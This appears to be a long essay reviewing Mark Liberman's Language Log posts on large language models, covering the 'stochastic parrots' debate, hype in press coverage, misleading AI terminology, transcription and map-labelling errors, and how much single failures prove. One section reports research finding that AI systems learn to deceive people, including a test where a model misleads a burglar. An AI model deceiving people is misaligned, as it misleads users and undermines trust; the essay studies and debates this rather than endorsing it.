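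A reader called Haamu objected that the word "probable" was dismissive and should at least be "probable and preferable", since the trainers' rankings also shape the output. Haamu made two other points, which Liberman called good and added to his post. The chatbot seemed to follow rules that made it refuse some requests, and it kept track of ideas over a long conversation. Haamu had spent two hours planning a book with ChatGPT, which kept track of the book's four organising concepts throughout. Liberman agreed that the refusals suggested an extra "just say no" layer. He bet that the ability to track context came from a bigger or more elaborate network, perhaps like an older recurrent design called Long Short-Term Memory, and not from a separate system. Another reader, Eric Ringger, confirmed that it came from the network itself, but said the design responsible was the transformer. Unlike the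 recurrent networks in Google's 2016 translation system, a transformer can draw directly on any earlier word within its length limit.

Two other readers observed that the new models had more or less mastered English grammar. Liberman saw this as the fulfilment of an idea from the 1950s. Zellig Harris, a linguist at Liberman's university, had claimed that syntax, meaning and the use of language in context would all emerge from the right mathematical analysis of very large amounts of text. Harris underestimated how much text it would take and had quite different mathematics in mind, but Liberman thought "the basic idea was the same". He added that children learn language from many orders of magnitude less data, and that many people think machines could too if their designers built in the right assumptions. He concluded that ChatGPT was an example of "how quantity can turn into quality" rather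 than a qualitative change in approach.

Liberman's view doesn't fully support either side of the public argument. He saw LLMs as an old method on a larger scale rather than the breakthrough enthusiasts wanted, much as he had described Microsoft's speech translator in 2012 as an evolutionary step. But he also granted that scale had produced abilities that smaller systems lacked, which poses a problem for anyone who calls LLMs mere autocomplete. A reader called DJL rejected this second point, arguing that a system that predicts the next word has learned no language at all, because a child acquires a mapping between sound and meaning, while the machine has only the distribution of words.

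Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has made the best-known argument of DJL's kind. In 2020, she and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. The following year, she and three colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post by a critic, cites the 2020 paper's claim that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. That claim soon proved false. One can still argue that a correct sum shows no grasp of meaning, but then the argument no longer predicts what the systems will be unable to do.

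In 2025 Liberman described himself as "generally among those" who see current LLMs as stochastic parrots, according to the same list of links, though he went on to quote reports that suggested otherwise. He and Bender disagree more than the shared phrase suggests, because if Harris was right, a machine can extract at least some meaning from text alone, and Bender says it can't. Liberman can consistently accept both Harris's view and the parrot label only if the label describes how an LLM works without limiting what it can learn.

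### Can a machine deceive without a motive?

By 2024 researchers were also reporting that AI systems deceive people. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) identified more than a dozen systems that had learned to do so. It counted behaviour as deceptive if people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, and discussed beliefs and goals only in an appendix. In a June 2024 post called "AI deception?", Liberman treated AI the way philosophers and psychologists treat animals.

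He explained the comparison in a follow-up Language Log post, *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, which quotes at length from a 2000 paper by Daniel Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone. They argued against what they called the argument by analogy, which holds that because I know a certain mental state causes a certain behaviour in me, I may infer the same state in a chimpanzee that behaves the same way. In their view, deception, grudges and reconciliation could have been fully operating among primates long before humans evolved the ability to think about other minds and reinterpreted the old behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions. They suggested that even in people, such descriptions are often convenient additions to behaviour that would have occurred without them. Liberman saw a parallel with the question of whether LLMs "understand" the logic of their complicated associations,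 and he asked the same question about humans.

This comparison shows why we shouldn't quickly infer a scheming mind from deceptive output. It doesn't show that the mind is absent, and since Povinelli's argument concerned thoughts about other minds, it doesn't rule out simpler goals and desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from animals. It argues that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to LLMs as we do to a dog, without supposing that they are exactly like human ones, while being more careful about consciousness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares recent claims about scheming AI, as a warning, with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, when a cycle of hype around an astonishing hypothesis helped mislead a whole field. But it grants that an AI system has now mastered natural language, which no ape did.

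The day after his post on Povinelli, Liberman wrote about *ChatGPT is bullshit*, in which Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) objected to calling an LLM's falsehoods "hallucinations", the word Liberman had used of Google Translate in 2017. They preferred "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense, which Liberman had long applied to journalists. The programmer Simon Willison quoted their main argument on his blog (Willison 2024). Developers design an LLM to produce a likely continuation of a text. If people write true sentences more often than chance, true continuations will be likelier than false ones and the chatbot will be right more often than chance, but it still won't have any intention to convey the truth. The three philosophers distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what one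 is doing. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt's bullshitter hides the fact that he doesn't care whether he speaks the truth. A reader called Cervantes pointed out that LLMs have no motives, so they cannot hide any. Liberman answered "Indeed" and added to the post that such systems should be seen as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". He did not say whose proxy. The natural reading is that the indifference belongs to the people who build, sell or use the chatbot, which would extend his old complaint about newsrooms. But Haamu's correction applies here too. Companies train chatbots towards answers that people judge to be better, and increasingly on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the answer. Training on such problems rewards accuracy directly, so "indifferent to truth"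 describes today's systems less well than those of 2022, whether or not they have motives.

Thilo Hagendorff, who tests LLMs for deception, said in an interview for Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* that deception is usually defined as requiring an intention to create a false belief for one's own benefit. He claimed to have measured only the ability to deceive. His test instructed a model to stop a burglar, and the model had to infer that misleading the burglar would help. Bender was more dismissive, calling the idea of deceptive AI "a classic trope in the annals of AI doom" in a podcast episode with the machine learning researcher Margaret Mitchell (Bender and Mitchell, 2024).

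Someone who acts on a false statement suffers the same harm whatever produced it, which is a good reason to study the behaviour first. Motives still matter for prediction, because a system that repeats deceptive patterns from its training should deceive in situations that resemble them, while one that pursues a stable goal may deceive in new ways when that serves the goal. *Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) tries to make this difference testable by defining broader versions of belief and desire that researchers could look for inside a model. Researchers can't look inside Povinelli's chimpanzees this way, so the animal comparison may prove less useful for AI than Liberman expected.

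### How the coverage built up ChatGPT

Liberman collected headlines, but he did not study the press coverage of ChatGPT systematically. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by seventeen prominent figures in technology, and articles in *The New York Times*, all from November 2022 to August 2024. He searched the newspaper for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot", discarded duplicates and irrelevant results by hand, and kept 86 articles. He then read all the material for recurring metaphors, motifs and stories.

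Bareis identified four building blocks of the hype. The companies presented text generators as sources of knowledge, as when ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything". Journalists and users then panicked about how uncanny the chatbots were, and his main example is Roose's conversation with Bing. The press portrayed the technology giants as fighting a battle. Finally, well-known figures spoke of the technology as either the end of humanity or something close to a religious calling. The idea of a battle came more from the *Times* than from the companies. The newspaper wrote of an "arms race", but Google's chief executive told one of its reporters that such talk sometimes worried him.

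These findings support Liberman's view that exaggeration passes between companies and reporters who both benefit from it. Bareis also borrows Frankfurt's concept to describe the people responsible. But the findings are a weak measurement of the coverage, because Bareis chose a single newspaper and does not report how many of the 86 articles were sensational or sceptical. Liberman's December 2022 list of links suggests that coverage was more mixed. *The Atlantic* published "ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think" one day after it pronounced the college essay dead, and *The Guardian* warned of "fluent bullshit". Bareis also includes implausibility in his definition of hype and then applies the term to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, so he assumes, with little argument, that those warnings are exaggerated.

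Bareis thinks that even criticising hype as implausible feeds the "attention machine", and that it is best to ignore the people who spread it or deny them a stage. He advises critics who can't do that to attack those people's standing to speak. Liberman has done the opposite for twenty years, betting that public correction works. The drop in overstated causal claims in British press releases gives him modest support.

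## What does he object to in the AI promotion of 2026, and how much do his examples show?

In 2026 AI companies announced solutions to famous mathematical problems, and investors promoted the technology on popular podcasts. Liberman responded with short posts on Language Log. He objected to words that overstate what the systems do, and he contrasted the large claims with small failures, such as a misspelled name or a mislabelled map.

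### Words that mean two things at once

Many words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. This is usually harmless. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls it strategic when a speaker means to convey different senses to different audiences, or a sense he can later deny. Puns are strategic in this way but do no damage. The paper objects to a kind found in AI that it calls "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", which is using a technically redefined word so that it suggests its everyday meaning, while keeping the narrow definition to fall back on.

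The word "agent" is a good example. In everyday use, an agent has goals, deliberates, and can be blamed for what it does. Google describes AI agents as software that pursues goals, shows "reasoning, planning, and memory", and has some autonomy, and one headline is about who is to blame when agents "screw up". If a critic asks what it means for the software to have goals, an engineer can answer that an agent is just a program that runs an LLM and its tools in a loop.

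The paper documents few cases of anybody making that retreat. The closest is a well-known study by Jason Wei and colleagues, who got LLMs to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the text, they leave open whether the network is really reasoning, but their title says the method "Elicits Reasoning".

LaCroix and colleagues also loosen their definition. They begin with what a speaker intends, then say that nobody has to intend deception, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it. This changes the charge from trickery to negligence, which is easier to support but covers a great many people, including Liberman, who wrote in 2017 of Google Translate's "hallucinations". LaCroix and colleagues don't accept scare quotes as an excuse. Their own history of the word makes it look less like a marketing device, since by 1982, long before anyone sold chatbots,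 a researcher in text processing was using it for complete misreadings that a system gave without warning.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents are new mainly in name. A simple loop can do a great deal if the model inside it is good enough. A group of agents produced the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026).

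Liberman posted the paper's abstract on 12 August, in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). He didn't assess its argument, but wrote that it reminded him of 1956, when the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". They meant processes whose complexity comes from how very many different parts, each possibly simple, work together. Liberman had found this in a 2025 post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks the duller name would have left us with "many fewer myths to contend with". The joke in Liberman's title, comparing the two names to a bureaucrat and a murderous poet, also comes from Shalizi's post.

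A dull name may not have helped much. "Large language model" is a dull name, and the hype has continued anyway. LaCroix and colleagues even list "language model" as a misleading term, because it suggests to outsiders that the system captures meaning.

### Blaming the wrong program

In July, Liberman had complained about another stretched term, "generative artificial intelligence." A footnote in an Indiana Court of Appeals decision suggested that it had helped to prepare an official trial transcript. Liberman credited the footnote to Judge Jeffrey Marchal, while 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Judge Paul Felix. The transcript contained wrong names and typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. It also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and a lawyer's objection to the bailiff.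 Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) reports that the court was still able to review the case, in which the defendant had received a 40-year sentence.

In Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* (2026), Liberman wrote that the errors almost certainly came from a speech-to-text system whose draft the court reporter had failed to correct. Such systems contain language models and use related methods for diarization (working out who said what), but in his view they do not use these models "generatively".

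He illustrated the difference in a comment under *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026), a post from the same month. During the Second World War, Alan Turing used a language model to estimate whether a candidate decryption of an Enigma message was plausible German. The model scored existing text. Older speech recognisers similarly used a language model to choose among the word sequences that fitted the sound.

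Liberman was right that a bad transcript is not evidence about chatbots. He and the court also agreed about who was responsible, since the footnote told users of such tools to proofread the results. His technical distinction between speech recognition and LLMs is weaker. A reader called Kakurady pointed out that several popular speech recognisers now use the same transformer design as LLMs, and that some include an LLM. Kakurady added that the court reporter might have used an AI assistant to revise the draft. Nobody in the discussion knew which software the reporter had used.

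Liberman's own description of YouTube's captions supports Kakurady. In *Name-transcription slop* (2025), he explained that current "end-to-end" systems turn sound into fragments of words. A program that writes a transcript fragment by fragment is generating text, much as Google Translate's decoder does, and it can produce spellings that no dictionary contains. In the credits of a radio programme, the captions turned Jennifer Munson into "Jennifer Mnson" and Brooke Gladstone into "Broo Gladstone", though they spelled Molly Rosen and Katya Rogers correctly.

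### Bad captions and a good proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder discussed the result on YouTube. In a post in Language Log's *Archive for Artificial intelligence*, Liberman wrote that the video's automatic transcript interested him most. Its first sentence was "Open eye claims to have solved the Navia Stokes Millennium problem." Elsewhere the transcript rendered OpenAI as "OpenMai" and "Omei", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as "Sam Outman".

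The result has a computer-checked proof. OpenAI's agents found a case in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches until part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published the readable proof alongside a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Cook quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. The controversy after the announcement concerned credit and unpublished work by outside mathematicians.

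The captions came from a different company's product doing a different job. For the proof, OpenAI had used an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Liberman's example therefore shows how uneven AI products are but does not count against the proof.

He also wrote as if Gemini, Google's LLM, had made the captions, and thought it odd that Gemini could not spell OpenAI. This conflicts with what he had written about the Indiana transcript. If YouTube uses Gemini for captions, a generative model can be responsible for a bad transcript, but if it uses a separate speech recogniser, Liberman himself blamed the wrong program.

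Better transcription was already available for at least one of his earlier examples. In January 2025 he had complained that YouTube turned the name of the news outlet Politico into "polio". A reader, Robert Irelan, ran the passage through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and posted the output in the comments at Language Log (2025). The medium-sized version of Whisper, at its default settings, spelled "Politico" correctly. Another reader suggested that YouTube could improve its captions simply by giving the captioning system the names in a video's written description.

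### Talking like Marc Andreessen

Liberman called the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2026 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast a "striking example of AI promotion (or AI hype, as you please)". But in *AI Spontaneities?*, posted on 4 June 2026, he wrote about how Andreessen talks and left the "extraordinary claims and predictions" for another time.

Unscripted speech is full of pauses, "uh" and "um", fillers such as "you know", repeated syllables, abandoned sentences and laughs. Linguists usually call these disfluencies. Liberman prefers "spontaneities", because fluent speakers produce them constantly and they often communicate something. In one line of his transcript, Andreessen says "they- yeah and they're- and they- they went to like a dozen locations". Liberman wrote that this is something "AI still can't do".

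Liberman took the idea from a project he had discussed in 2024, which recreated old arguments before the US Supreme Court. Actors read transcripts from before 1955, when the court began to record its hearings, and software changed their voices. The results were good, but the transcripts had left out the spontaneous features of speech, and even a skilled actor doesn't put most of them back. A speech system that learns mainly from tidy text and people reading aloud will also lack most of them.

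This would explain why AI voices sound too smooth, but it doesn't show that they have to. Liberman conceded this at the end of the June post. He had "no doubt" that engineers could train even the simplest systems to talk like Andreessen, though "the underlying mechanisms would obviously be very different". That changes the claim from what AI can do to how it does it. The difference in mechanisms may be real. One reader noticed that Andreessen hesitated less when talking about the early internet, which he knows intimately, than about police cameras, which suggests that his hesitations reflect the effort of working out what to say. A system could learn where an "um" usually goes without any such effort.

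Liberman tested no speech system for the June post, and he had already heard one do part of what he said AI could not. In October 2024 he gave one of his old posts to Google's NotebookLM, which turned it into a podcast with two artificial hosts. In *AI triumphs… and also fails*, he called the result "stunningly lifelike", with "laughter at appropriate times". Laughter is on his list of spontaneities. A reader quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had tried the same product and found that the voices "dropped in plenty of phatics for camouflage" (phatics are the small noises and phrases that keep a conversation going). Farrell also found that the hosts badly misreported his arguments, so in 2024 the product imitated casual talk better than it conveyed content. Liberman's "still can't" was therefore too strong, although the imitation was still some way from Andreessen's tangle of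 restarts.

### The map of Africa

"The singularity may have arrived," Liberman wrote on 2 August, "but AI systems still can't label diagrams." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth escapes human control. His evidence in *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) was a map of Africa from a US government presentation. Reuters had found a watermark in the map showing that it was made with OpenAI's tools. The map showed the Ivory Coast as landlocked, and the area labelled Nigeria included no part of Nigeria.

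A reader called AntC worked out what had probably happened by comparing the map with a printed atlas. The coloured areas roughly matched river basins. The shape labelled "Nigeria" was roughly the area that drains into Lake Chad, and the "Ivory Coast" label pointed to a shape containing Lake Malawi. Liberman replied that OpenAI's program had apparently chosen a map of drainage basins and put country names on it. He added that the program could also put absurd labels on an accurate political map, as one of his earlier posts had shown.

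Those earlier posts gave him better evidence than the map did. In August and September 2025 he asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, for several labelled pictures, and it repeatedly drew good pictures with ridiculous labels. He expected it to label pictures it had not drawn at least as badly. He then uploaded one and reported, in an update to *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), that he had been wrong and GPT-5 "did OK". He left himself a note to find out what the difference was.

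In the failures, the program had to draw a picture and place the words and pointing lines inside it, whereas with the uploaded picture it only had to label what was already there. That difference matters for the claim he made a year later. Jonathan Smith, a reader of the 2026 post, made nearly the same distinction when he said that the trouble was with making diagrams, not labelling them. A chatbot can avoid this weakness by writing a short program that draws a map from a database of borders and positions each name by its coordinates, but the user has to ask for this or the product has to be set up to do it.

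### What a single failure can prove

One bad map is enough to refute anyone who says that a system never makes bad maps. It says very little about how often the system fails. If a system fails on a proportion p of requests, and people make n independent requests, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system ruins one map in 100,000 and people ask for a million, about ten maps will be bad, and the chance of at least one bad map is above 99.99%. A system that ruins one map in ten will also produce bad maps. Newspapers print embarrassing maps and not ordinary ones, so a reader who sees a bad map in the news can hardly tell which of the two systems made it.

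Liberman's deliberate tests of GPT-5 are more informative, because he chose the requests before he knew the results. If a system failed one time in ten, three independent attempts would all fail only one time in a thousand. A few attempts can therefore show that a problem is common, at least for the kind of request he tried.

A single success can refute a claim about every system, such as "AI systems still can't label diagrams," which his uploaded picture had already refuted. Whisper's "Politico" and NotebookLM's laughter likewise show that some errors come from a particular product rather than the technology, as DeepL's better translations did in 2018. These checks date from 2024 and 2025 and don't establish how reliable the systems were. They probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do, since speech and image systems have had another year or more to improve.

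Liberman caught YouTube's captions garbling names in January 2025, in December 2025 and again after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a span of about 20 months. This counts against the usual reply to examples like his, which is that the fault will soon disappear. Because he chose the examples, they can't show whether errors became rarer, only that Google had not eliminated them, even though another free system had got the first example right. Google may prefer a cheaper model for captioning an enormous number of videos.

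The best defence of his method is that people use the product in front of them, not the strongest model in a laboratory. A deaf viewer who reads "Sam Outman" is not helped by an unreleased model that can do advanced mathematics. Courts have more at stake. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026), the AI-generated transcript of a suspect's police interview contained a mistake in a case about whether he had asked for a lawyer. The mistake did not affect the ruling because the judge listened to the recording, but nobody seems to have checked the map of Africa in the same way.

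This defence justifies testing the products that promoters describe, but Liberman did not test a good candidate. The passage he transcribed from Rogan's podcast is about Flock, a camera system that Andreessen called "one of our companies". Andreessen said that cities all over the country use it, and that its AI can find a car by its distinctive markings even without a number plate. Liberman marked every hesitation in the passage but did not ask how often the system picks out the wrong car.
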